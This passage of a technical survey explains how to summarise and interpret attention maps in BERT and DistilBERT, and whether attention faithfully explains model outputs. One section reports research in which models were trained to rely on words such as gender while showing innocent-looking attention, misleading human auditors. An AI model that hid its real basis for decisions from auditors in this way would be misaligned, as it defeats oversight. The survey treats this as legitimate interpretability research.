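Two other common summaries are the average share that tokens give to the token just before them and the average share they give to [SEP], which is at position s:

P = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁ (for i from 2 to n)

S = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢₛ

All four depend on the length of the text. To illustrate this, the table gives their values for a head that spreads its attention perfectly evenly:

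| Summary | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Mean distance (tokens) | 6.7 | 66.7 |
| Share given to the previous token | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Share given to [SEP] | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The head does the same thing in both texts, but its entropy rises from 3.0 to 5.3. The measure Ostmeier and colleagues used, one minus the sum of the squared weights, is less sensitive to length at this end of the scale, rising only from 0.95 to 0.995.

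Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln n, is a common way to correct for text length, but it does not work for every head. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens now scores 1 at both lengths, as it should. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over ten nearby tokens has a raw entropy of 2.30 in both texts, but normalising creates a difference, giving 0.77 in the short text and 0.43 in the long one. Real networks contain both kinds of head, so no single formula removes the effect of length, and comparing texts of equal length is safer.

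Attention to [SEP] can also inflate mean distance, because [SEP] comes at the end of the text. In a 200-token text, a token at position 10 that gives half its weight to [SEP] adds 95 to its mean distance from that weight alone. A head may therefore seem to make long-range connections when it mostly attends to [SEP], so it is better to compute distance over ordinary words only.

### What averaging can hide

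Researchers often average the 12 attention maps in a layer, which can hide the patterns of individual heads. For example, suppose a text has two tokens and a layer has two heads. In one head, each token attends only to itself, and in the other, each token attends only to the other token. The average map has 0.5 in every cell, which is also the average for two heads that spread their attention evenly.

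Computing the summary for each head before averaging avoids the problem. Both heads in the first pair have an entropy of 0, so their average is 0, whereas the average for the even pair is 0.69. Averaging the maps first gives both pairs an entropy of 0.69.

Averaging attention maps over texts can be just as misleading. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, studied BERT on passages of 128 tokens. The summed maps of many passages showed little except a diagonal line, as if tokens mainly attended to themselves and their neighbours. But the map of a single passage in the last layer had most of its weight in a few columns, which belonged to full stops and commas. Punctuation falls in different places in different passages, so these columns blur when the maps are added together, while the weak diagonal stays in place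 and builds up. Summaries by token type, such as the share of attention given to punctuation, avoid this problem.

### Graphs and topological features

Unlike the summaries above, a graph can show how the connections in an attention map fit together. To build one, a researcher chooses a threshold, treats each token as a point and links two tokens wherever the weight between them reaches the threshold. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, used such graphs, built from BERT's maps, to distinguish machine-written from human text.

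Some of the features are *topological*: they describe how a graph is connected, regardless of where its points lie. If the direction of attention doesn't matter, the main two are the Betti numbers β₀ and β₁. β₀ is the number of separate pieces in the graph, and β₁ is the number of independent loops, which equals the number of links minus the number of tokens plus β₀.

Kushnareva and colleagues illustrate this with "I love you", which has five tokens including [CLS] and [SEP]. In one head of BERT's first layer, the graph has six links when they drop weights below 0.2. The links join all five tokens, so β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. At a higher threshold, the graph splits into two pieces with no loops, so three links remain. Once the threshold exceeds every weight, no links remain and β₀ is 5.

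Since the numbers change with the threshold, the researchers computed them at several thresholds. They also made a *barcode*, in which a bar for each piece or loop runs from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it disappears. A long bar represents a structure that persists over a wide range of thresholds. The researchers used the number of bars and the mean and variance of their lengths as features of the text. For graphs that keep the direction of attention, the features include the number of links, the number of directed cycles and the number of groups whose tokens can all reach one another by following directed links.

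Their last set of features compares the graph with a template, such as "every token attends to the one before it":

d = √(links found in only one of the two graphs / total links in both)

In a five-token text, the previous-token template has four links. If a head's graph also has four links and three of them match, each graph has one link that the other lacks, and d = √(2/8) = 0.5. An exact match gives 0, and no shared links gives 1.

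Text length also affects these graphs. At a threshold of 0.01, attention spread evenly across tokens produces every possible link in a 20-token text, where each weight is 0.05, and none in a 200-token text, where each is 0.005. Kushnareva and colleagues cut their texts to at most 128 tokens, so length differences remain only where a text is shorter than that. The number of features also grows quickly, since five graph measures at six thresholds for DistilBERT's 72 heads give 2,160 numbers per text. This makes correcting for multiple tests even more important.

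### What researchers found BERT's heads doing

Most of what is known about individual heads comes from BERT. Clark and colleagues recorded the attention maps of all 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each. Many heads followed simple positional patterns. On average, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five did the same for the next token. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word typically received more than 10% of it, which makes their output close to an average of the whole passage.

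In BERT's last layer, attention from [CLS] had an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as even attention over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues connect this with BERT's training to judge whether two passages belong together, which requires [CLS] to gather information from the whole input. DistilBERT was trained without that task, so its [CLS] may behave differently.

They also tested whether any heads' attention matches the grammatical relations between words. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, and compared these predictions with hand-labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. As a baseline, they used the best fixed rule, such as "always pick the next word" or "always pick the word two places back".

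| Relation | Best BERT head | Accuracy | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" or "a" to its noun | Layer 8, head 11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | Layer 8, head 10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive to its noun | Layer 7, head 6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition to its object | Layer 9, head 6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | Layer 4, head 10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject to its verb | Layer 8, head 2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
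| All relations together | Layer 7, head 6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The results for determiners and direct objects are striking because BERT's training included no grammatical labels. But the baseline is essential for interpreting accuracy. For nouns that modify other nouns, the accuracy of 70.4% barely exceeds the 70.2% achieved by always picking the next word. No single head handles grammar as a whole. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to combine all 144 heads, with weights that depended on the words involved, and it correctly identified the word on which another word depends 77% of the time. The grammatical information is therefore spread across many heads, and a study that examines one head at a time will miss much of it.

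One head also did fairly well at finding what a word refers back to. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple set of rules. Because this was the best of 144 heads, luck could explain some of its 13-point lead over the nearest-mention method, but probably not all of it.

### Why so much attention goes to [SEP]

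Clark and colleagues' most surprising result was that BERT gave much of its attention to tokens with no meaning of their own. Its early layers attended heavily to [CLS] and its last layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Each passage contained two [SEP] tokens, which would together receive about 1.6% of the attention if it were spread evenly across a 128-token passage.

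In the heads concerned, more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to itself and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against the idea that [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage for other tokens to use, because we would then expect it to attend broadly to the passage.

Clark and colleagues suggest instead that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. Every row of an attention map has to sum to one, so a head can't switch off when its usual pattern doesn't apply. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs. Words other than nouns have no such link to make, and most of them attend to [SEP]. Heads may put unused weight on [SEP], [CLS], full stops and commas because BERT's training never masked the first two, and the other two are among the most common tokens in ordinary text.

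As a further test, they measured how much BERT's error in predicting hidden words would change with a tiny change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, changing it had very little effect. This fits the no-op account, but testing tiny changes doesn't establish what would happen if all the attention to [SEP] were removed. The weight would have to go to other tokens, whose value vectors might have a large effect on the output.

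The account also depends on the value vector of [SEP]. If it is close to zero, a head that attends to [SEP] adds almost nothing to the running sum. If it is large but the same in every text, the head adds a constant that the rest of the network can learn to offset. If it varies with the text, attention to [SEP] may carry information. A researcher can check this in DistilBERT by capturing the value vectors and multiplying them by the attention weights.

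Tokens that collect attention in this way are now called *attention sinks*. Hugging Face's library includes code for models with a built-in sink, an extra score in the softmax total that belongs to no token. Suppose a head has scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the sink's score is 3. The total rises from 11.107 to 31.193, and the three weights fall from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. They now sum to 0.36, so the head adds about a third of what it would add without the sink. DistilBERT has no built-in sink, so real tokens such as [SEP] act as sinks instead.

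### Dropping [SEP] and rescaling the rest

If attention to [SEP] does nothing, it seems reasonable to remove it and rescale the remaining weights so that each row sums to one again. For every token j other than [SEP], the new weight is

bᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / (1 − aᵢₛ)

Dropping [SEP] and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives exactly the weights the head would have produced if [SEP] had been missing from its softmax and everything else had stayed the same. But this step can change a result considerably. For example, suppose one head gives 0.90 to [SEP], 0.06 to "film" and 0.04 to "plot", while another gives 0.10 to [SEP], 0.54 to "film" and 0.36 to "plot". After rescaling, both give 0.60 to "film" and 0.40 to "plot".

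The first head placed very little of its attention on the two words and the second placed most of its attention there, but their rescaled maps are identical. Rescaling raises the first head's entropy from 0.39 to 0.67 and lowers the second's from 0.93 to 0.67. A study could therefore find a difference between two generators before rescaling and none after it, or the reverse.

It is best to report the share of attention given to [SEP] separately, and to give the other summaries both with and without it. When averaging rescaled rows, a researcher can also weight each row by 1 − aᵢₛ, the share of its attention not on [SEP], so that a row with 90% of its attention on [SEP] counts a tenth as much as a row with none. An average over words should usually also exclude the rows for [CLS] and [SEP], because these tokens are not words.

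Some analyses are less sensitive to whether special tokens are included. Clark and colleagues ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when they tested attention heads for grammar and found that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads, because rescaling the weights doesn't change which word a head attends to most.

Punctuation is harder to deal with because full stops and commas may act as attention sinks but are also part of the text. If one generator writes long sentences full of commas and another writes short ones, removing punctuation from the maps removes part of a real difference in style, but if punctuation is kept, a difference in attention may only reflect the number of commas. The share of tokens that are punctuation is easy to count and should appear next to any such result.

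### Similar maps with different outputs

Halevi and colleagues' recent study confirms some earlier findings about BERT. In the first layer, [CLS] received the most attention. By the last layer, nearly all the heads had similar maps, with columns of heavy weight on full stops and commas. From the maps alone, these heads appear to do much the same thing.

The researchers then compared the heads' outputs. Each head produces a vector of 64 numbers for every token, and the researchers took the dot product of every pair of these vectors to see which tokens the head made similar. On this measure, the heads of the last layer differed clearly. Head 8 tended to match repeated words across the whole passage, such as "airport" near the beginning and again more than 100 tokens later. The other heads mostly matched tokens closer together, at an average distance below 50 tokens. In a typical passage, different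 heads also centred their matches on different words.

Longer vectors give larger dot products, so some of these matches may reflect the vectors' length more than their similarity. The contrast still matters when summarising attention maps, because heads with nearly the same weights can add different vectors to the running sum if their value vectors differ. Similarly, two texts might give the same attention entropy in DistilBERT's last layer even though the heads' outputs differ greatly.

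### Visualisation tools and what they show in DistilBERT

The most direct way to examine an attention map is to draw it. BertViz, a tool introduced in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), extends an earlier program that overlays the attention of several heads in a layer. It adds a "model view", which displays every head in every layer at once, and a "neuron view", which shows how the individual numbers in a query and a key combine into a weight. A copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, includes the setting that returns attention weights when loading BERT but not the one that selects the eager implementation. Users of the current version of Hugging Face's library need to add the missing setting themselves.

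Wang and colleagues' tool, Dodrio, adds information about language. It draws each head as a circle coloured by two scores. The syntactic score is the head's best accuracy on any grammatical relation, measured as in Clark and colleagues' test. The semantic score measures how closely the attention each word receives matches the strength of its sentiment, or its importance to the model's prediction if no sentiment scores are available. The circle's size shows the head's "importance", which by default is its maximum attention weight, averaged over the texts.

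Wang and colleagues used the tool to compare DistilBERT with BERT. DistilBERT's early layers contained grammatical and semantic heads much like BERT's, but the heads in its later layers matched both kinds of information less well than BERT's did. Wang and colleagues suggest that these later heads may have learned something about language that neither score measures. The heads may instead put most of their attention on [SEP] and punctuation, which would also give low scores. The share of attention on those tokens would help to decide between the two explanations, but the paper does not report it.

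All of DistilBERT's heads had an importance close to 1, whereas BERT's varied. Importance here is a head's maximum attention weight, and a high value only means that the head concentrates its attention somewhere, not that DistilBERT needs the head. A head that puts nearly all its attention on [SEP] would also score close to 1 if the calculation includes that token. Testing whether the model needs a head requires removing it and measuring how much worse the model performs.

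Wang and colleagues offer these observations as starting points for proper experiments and give no accuracy figures for individual DistilBERT heads. Repeating Clark and colleagues' grammar test on DistilBERT would be straightforward because it could use the same labelled sentences and fixed-rule baselines. A head that links objects to verbs may well remain in DistilBERT after the copying of BERT's layers, but not necessarily with the same layer and head number.

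## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

An explanation of a model's output is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the output. It can be one without the other. Suppose the film-review classifier labels "Thin plot, but I loved every minute" as positive, and [CLS] gives most of its last-layer attention to "loved". People who see a map of this attention would probably conclude that "loved" produced the label, but the map would look just as convincing if the classifier had relied on "but" instead.

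Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's output. Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word and carries information in a running state. Most of these networks had a single attention layer just before the output, with one weight per word.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

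Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that very different weights should lead to a different output. Their experiments mainly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions, which they trained to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

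For the first test, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by two other measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. Leave-one-out is the change in output after removing the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.40 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order.

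| Texts | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging network: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST), negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb), negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball posts, in a baseball-or-hockey task | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records of diabetic patients | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

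The averaging network in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer combines them. Its attention weights agreed with the gradients much better. In a BiLSTM, the vector at each position also depends on the other words, so a large weight at "plot" may reflect information from the words around it.

A low correlation does not show which of the two measures is wrong. Jain and Wallace accept that gradients are not a ground truth, and that many unimportant words in a text could add noise to τ. They reply that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average, although noise should have lowered that agreement too. This reasonably answers the point about noise, but gradients and leave-one-out both measure how sensitive the output is to changing one word, so they may agree partly because they miss the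 same things.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weights more directly by setting some to zero, rescaling the rest and checking whether the label changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels. In the recurrent versions that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label in 7.6% to 12.2% of texts where removing a random one did not. The reverse happened in under 3% of texts, and in 84% to 90% neither removal changed the label.

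The label may stay the same because several sentences support it. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the label changed, reasoning that a good ranking of importance should need few removals. Removing items in order of attention usually took fewer removals than removing them at random. But in every network that mixed context into its word or sentence vectors, a ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than a ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Some networks kept their original label until nearly all the items had been removed.

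In networks without this mixing, far fewer removals were enough to change the label, and attention did about as well as the gradients or better. Both studies therefore suggest that attention weights are less reliable as explanations when the vectors they apply to already combine many words.

### Different weights, same output

In their second test, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would give the same output. For one negative film review, the BiLSTM gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and also gave 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

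They then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original weights while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the difference came close to the maximum. Records of diabetic patients were an exception, probably because a few words in them clearly indicate the diagnosis. Moving attention away from those words changed the output.

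Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights separately for each text. Inserting weights this way does not show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. For example, if a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either word could account for the label. Jain and Wallace had already answered that a model should highlight both words in such a case.

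Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own tests on BiLSTMs. To see whether attention was needed, they trained versions with equal weights on every word. They also trained "adversaries", complete networks trained to match the original's predictions while producing different attention weights. Finally, to see whether attention weights helped a simpler network that processes each word without context, they gave it fixed weights. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

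| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, its own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary, average divergence above 0.4 | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
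| Simple network, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from a stronger adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial models confirm part of Jain and Wallace's claim, since a trained network can reach the same accuracy with quite different attention. On the diabetes records, however, pushing the divergence in attention close to its maximum lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.643. Some variation is also normal without adversarial training. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the BiLSTM from eight random starting points, its attention varied considerably on records without diabetes but little on SST sentences.

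The simple network did best with the BiLSTM's weights on three of the four datasets, and did badly with the adversary's weights on every dataset except anaemia. Ordinary attention therefore carries information about which words matter for the task. This does not establish faithfulness, because weights can pick out relevant words even if the network that produced them relied on something else.

Equal attention weights lowered the BiLSTM's score on SST by less than 0.01. The loss was also below 0.01 on two news datasets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped from the later tests because attention that a network hardly needs can't explain much about its output. SST is also the training data for the DistilBERT film-review classifier, so it would make sense to run the same check on that classifier before interpreting any attention maps.

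### Models trained to show misleading attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, included BERT in their experiments, which makes their results more relevant to DistilBERT. They chose words that a model needs for a task and trained it to use them while giving them almost no attention. To do this they added a penalty to the training loss:

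−λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention on the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is 2.3 when the words receive 90% of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%. In BERT, the penalty applied to attention from the [CLS] token, averaged over heads.

| Task | Words to hide | Accuracy without those words | Ordinary BERT: accuracy, attention on them | Penalised BERT: accuracy, attention on them |
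|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Gender words | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment of a review followed by an unrelated sentence | The whole review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |
| Admission to graduate school | Rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7%, 2.6% | 76.2%, under 0.1% |

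Without the review, BERT could do no better than guessing in the sentiment task. The penalised model was right 90.9% of the time, so it must have used the review, although an attention map would suggest that it had relied on the unrelated sentence. Pruthi and colleagues had also blocked attention between the hidden words and the others, so the information could not have moved into neighbouring words.

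The researchers traced how two smaller models did this. A BiLSTM passed the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer, and it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time after they set all attention to the gender words to zero. A model that could not pass information between positions made the vectors of the hidden words much longer, so a tiny weight still had a large effect.

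Pruthi and colleagues also asked three graduate students whether gender had influenced a BiLSTM's predictions of people's occupations. The students answered yes for 66% of the examples when the original attention was highlighted and for none when the misleading attention was, although both models relied on gender. They rated the misleading explanations almost as highly as the originals for how well they captured the reasons for a prediction (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4).

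These results show that accurate predictions barely constrain attention weights, so an auditor who has to rely on a company's attention maps can't rule out that the company trained the model to produce innocent-looking ones. The results do not show that an ordinary DistilBERT's attention is misleading, because that model was not trained to hide anything.

### How far the early results apply to DistilBERT

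The figures for recurrent networks do not apply to DistilBERT, which has 72 heads in six layers instead of one set of weights. Serrano and Smith point out that they did not test this kind of attention. But their explanation for the failures still applies, because DistilBERT mixes context into every hidden state five times before its last layer.

DistilBERT's design also weakens the link between last-layer attention and the output. In the recurrent classifiers, the final stage received only what passed through the attention layer. In DistilBERT, [CLS] adds information to its running sum in each layer. If it added the sentiment of "loved" in layer 3, the classifier can use it even if [CLS] attends only to [SEP] in layer 6.

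The most direct evidence comes from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), which compared attention with gradients on 100 examples, using a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST sentences. The average Spearman rank correlation was 0.12 in the first layer and 0.09 in the last. Spearman's correlation tends to be higher than Kendall's τ for the same data, so DistilBERT's attention appears to agree with gradients even less than the BiLSTM's did.

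### Many weights can give a head the same output

Different attention weights can give a head exactly the same output. Suppose a head has three tokens with values of 1, 2 and 3, each a single number for simplicity. Weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 give an output of 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.80. Weights of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35 also sum to one and also give 1.80. Later parts of the network receive only the head's output, so the two sets of weights affect them identically.

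Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, when the text is long enough, different attention weights can produce the same output in any head. They call weights *identifiable* if the head's output determines them uniquely. A DistilBERT head's value vectors have 64 numbers, so a change to one row of weights must satisfy 64 equations to leave the output unchanged, and one more to keep the row's sum at 1. A 200-token text has 200 weights in each row, which leaves at least 200 − 65 = 135 independent directions in which the row can change without affecting the output. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive. The proof applies to texts of at least 66 tokens. In a ten-token sentence, the output may determine the weights uniquely.

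The main reply is that the head's queries and keys determine which of these possible weights it uses. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticises the proof for ignoring this step and argues that the size of the key vectors affects whether weights are identifiable.

In practice, changing the query alone would rarely give different weights and the same output. A query has 64 numbers, so with the keys held fixed, a head can produce at most a 64-dimensional family of rows of attention weights. The possible rows for 200 tokens form a 199-dimensional space, and those that preserve the output form a subset with at least 135 dimensions. Since 64 and 135 add up to 199, the two sets would normally meet only at isolated points.

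This reply shows that the weights are a definite fact about DistilBERT's computation, but some details of them may still be irrelevant to the label, because the later layers depend only on each head's output.

Brunner and colleagues propose *effective attention*, which subtracts from each row of attention weights the component that has no influence on the output. In the three-token example, effective attention is about 0.13, 0.26 and 0.39, which again gives 1.80. The third token now has the largest weight instead of the first. In BERT, effective attention matched ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from it as texts became longer. The peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared, which supports the view that this attention has little effect.

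Effective attention is hard to interpret. The three numbers in the example sum to 0.77 instead of 1, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant, "efficient" attention, whose weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. A more serious problem is that effective attention depends only on the head's output and the value vectors. Every set of weights that gives 1.80 in the example has the same effective attention, so it can't show which set the head used.

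### Weighting by the size of the value vector

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes accounting for the value vectors by multiplying each one by the head's part of the output table and by its attention weight, then measuring the length of the result. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and the token's transformed vector has a length of 0.1, the contribution has a length of 0.08. A second token with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, five times as much, even though a map of attention weights would rank it lower.

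This correction would expose the model in Pruthi and colleagues' study that compensated for small weights with longer vectors.

However, a vector's length doesn't show its direction. Two contributions of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the later layers. The method also covers only one layer at a time, so it can't trace a word's influence through to the label.

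### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema tried to follow attention through all the layers. Their method, *attention rollout*, begins by averaging the heads in each layer. It then mixes the averaged map W with the identity matrix I, a table in which every token attends only to itself:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The second half represents the residual connection, which carries each token's vector past the attention step. Multiplying the A tables of successive layers estimates how much each original token contributes to each final position.

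Suppose a two-layer model processes a text of two tokens, and both layers have the same average attention map. The first token's attention weights are 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the second token, and the second token's are 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on itself. Averaging this map with the identity matrix changes the rows to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, 0.8. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path through the two layers and adds the results. For the first token's weight on itself, the path that stays on the first token contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the path through the second token contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The first token's rollout is therefore 0.44 on itself and 0.56 on the second token, compared with raw attention of 0.2 and 0.8.

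A related method, *attention flow*, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum amount that could flow from each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. Attention flow takes far longer to compute because its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared the last-layer scores with gradients and with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" token.

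| Last-layer scores | Small transformer: replacing words | Small transformer: gradients | DistilBERT on SST: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The improvement on the verb task is large, but in DistilBERT all three correlations are close to zero. The verb task may be easier for these methods because a verb's number usually depends on one noun, whereas the sentiment of a review can come from many words in combination. The DistilBERT test used only gradients, so the low agreement could partly reflect poor gradients. Replacing words one at a time would have provided a second check.

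Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward steps, and averaging removes the differences between heads. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection in each layer. Over six layers, this gives the path that uses only residual connections a share of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, regardless of the actual sizes of the vectors.

Rollout also does not depend on the label. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to images, notes that the method estimates each part's contribution to [CLS] regardless of which label scores highest. For a film review, rollout would give the same map whether the label being explained was "positive" or "negative".

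*AtMan* (2023) compared rollout with a method that suppresses attention to each part of the input and measures the change in output. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout's average precision in finding the relevant text was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the other method. The missing label information may have contributed to rollout's poor result, but the test also used decoders. Abnar and Zuidema had designed rollout for encoders and warned that it would favour early tokens in a decoder.

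*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes a narrower claim for the method. It uses rollout to describe propagation through the attention maps and explicitly distinguishes this from how the hidden states change.

### Gradient-based attribution

Gradients take in what rollout omits. A researcher picks a label, computes how its score s would change with a tiny change to each number in a token's embedding, and combines the results into one value per token. One common way is to multiply each gradient by the number it belongs to and add up the products:

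attribution of token i = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂s/∂xᵢₖ

Here xᵢₖ is the k-th of the 768 numbers in token i's embedding. The calculation runs back through all six layers, so it includes value vectors, feed-forward steps and residual connections. It also gives separate results for "positive" and "negative".

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so their results omit any effect a word had on the output by changing those weights. An ordinary gradient in DistilBERT includes that effect because it also passes through the queries and keys.

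Gradients can mislead because they describe only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" each add 1 to a score that can't exceed 1. When both words are present, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Leave-one-out also gives zero for each word, because the other is enough to keep the score at 1, but removing both would lower it to 0. Since the two measures can agree and both be misleading, their agreement in Jain and Wallace's study is not decisive.

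The integrated gradients method handles this case by averaging the gradients as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to the real text. In the example, each word has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each receives 0.5 and together they account for the whole score. The result depends on the starting point, but DistilBERT has no obvious neutral text. A row of [MASK] tokens and a row of [PAD] tokens could give different explanations of the same label.

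### Redirecting attention in a working model

If attention weights control what a model does, changing them should change its behaviour in a predictable way. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this on four decoders in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a sentence, so they added a fixed amount to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer.

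The largest addition, 2, raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24% in the cases Dangal and Shakya checked. They found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances offset small losses at longer ones. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing and does not control it.

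The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so a rise of at most 24% in average attention is modest. The researchers confirmed the rise only for tokens five places back, although many of the tests with no effect were at distances of 40 or more. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", but the paper's only formula for degradation measures the fall in attention with distance, so it is unclear how well these figures reflect the models' predictions.

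Dangal and Shakya's second argument has a more serious problem. Its results are what one would expect if attention mattered, but they present them as the opposite. They placed a fact among similar distracting facts and tested whether each model could still find it. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller LLaMA model in 58.5%. OPT also kept more of its attention at that distance, about 18% of its five-token level compared with 10% for LLaMA.

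Another pattern in their data fits their conclusion better. Both models succeeded more often as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, even though average attention fell. However, increasing the distance also moved the facts further apart, which may have made them easier to distinguish. The study also included distilgpt2, a compressed GPT-2 with six layers like DistilBERT, but only in this test, where it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

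Dangal and Shakya found that inserting new commas between clauses harmed predictions less than inserting random words. However, they put the random words in different places from the commas, so position could explain some of the difference. They offer the reasonable hypothesis that a comma helps through the information collected in its hidden state, so extra attention to existing commas adds little.

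### Whether a position still represents its word

An attention map labels its rows and columns with words, but after the first layer a head works on hidden states that already combine several words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token influenced each hidden state in BERT. A token's median share of the total influence on its own hidden state was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest influence for about 30% of hidden states.

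Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) argue against the usual way of interpreting attention in *LLMs Explain't*. They had hoped to find heads that link specific words to general ones, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog", but found that by the middle layers, hidden states no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as the original embeddings. They then shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the attention maps still seemed to show linguistic structure. A map that looks meaningful even after such changes is poor evidence that a head has found a relation between words.

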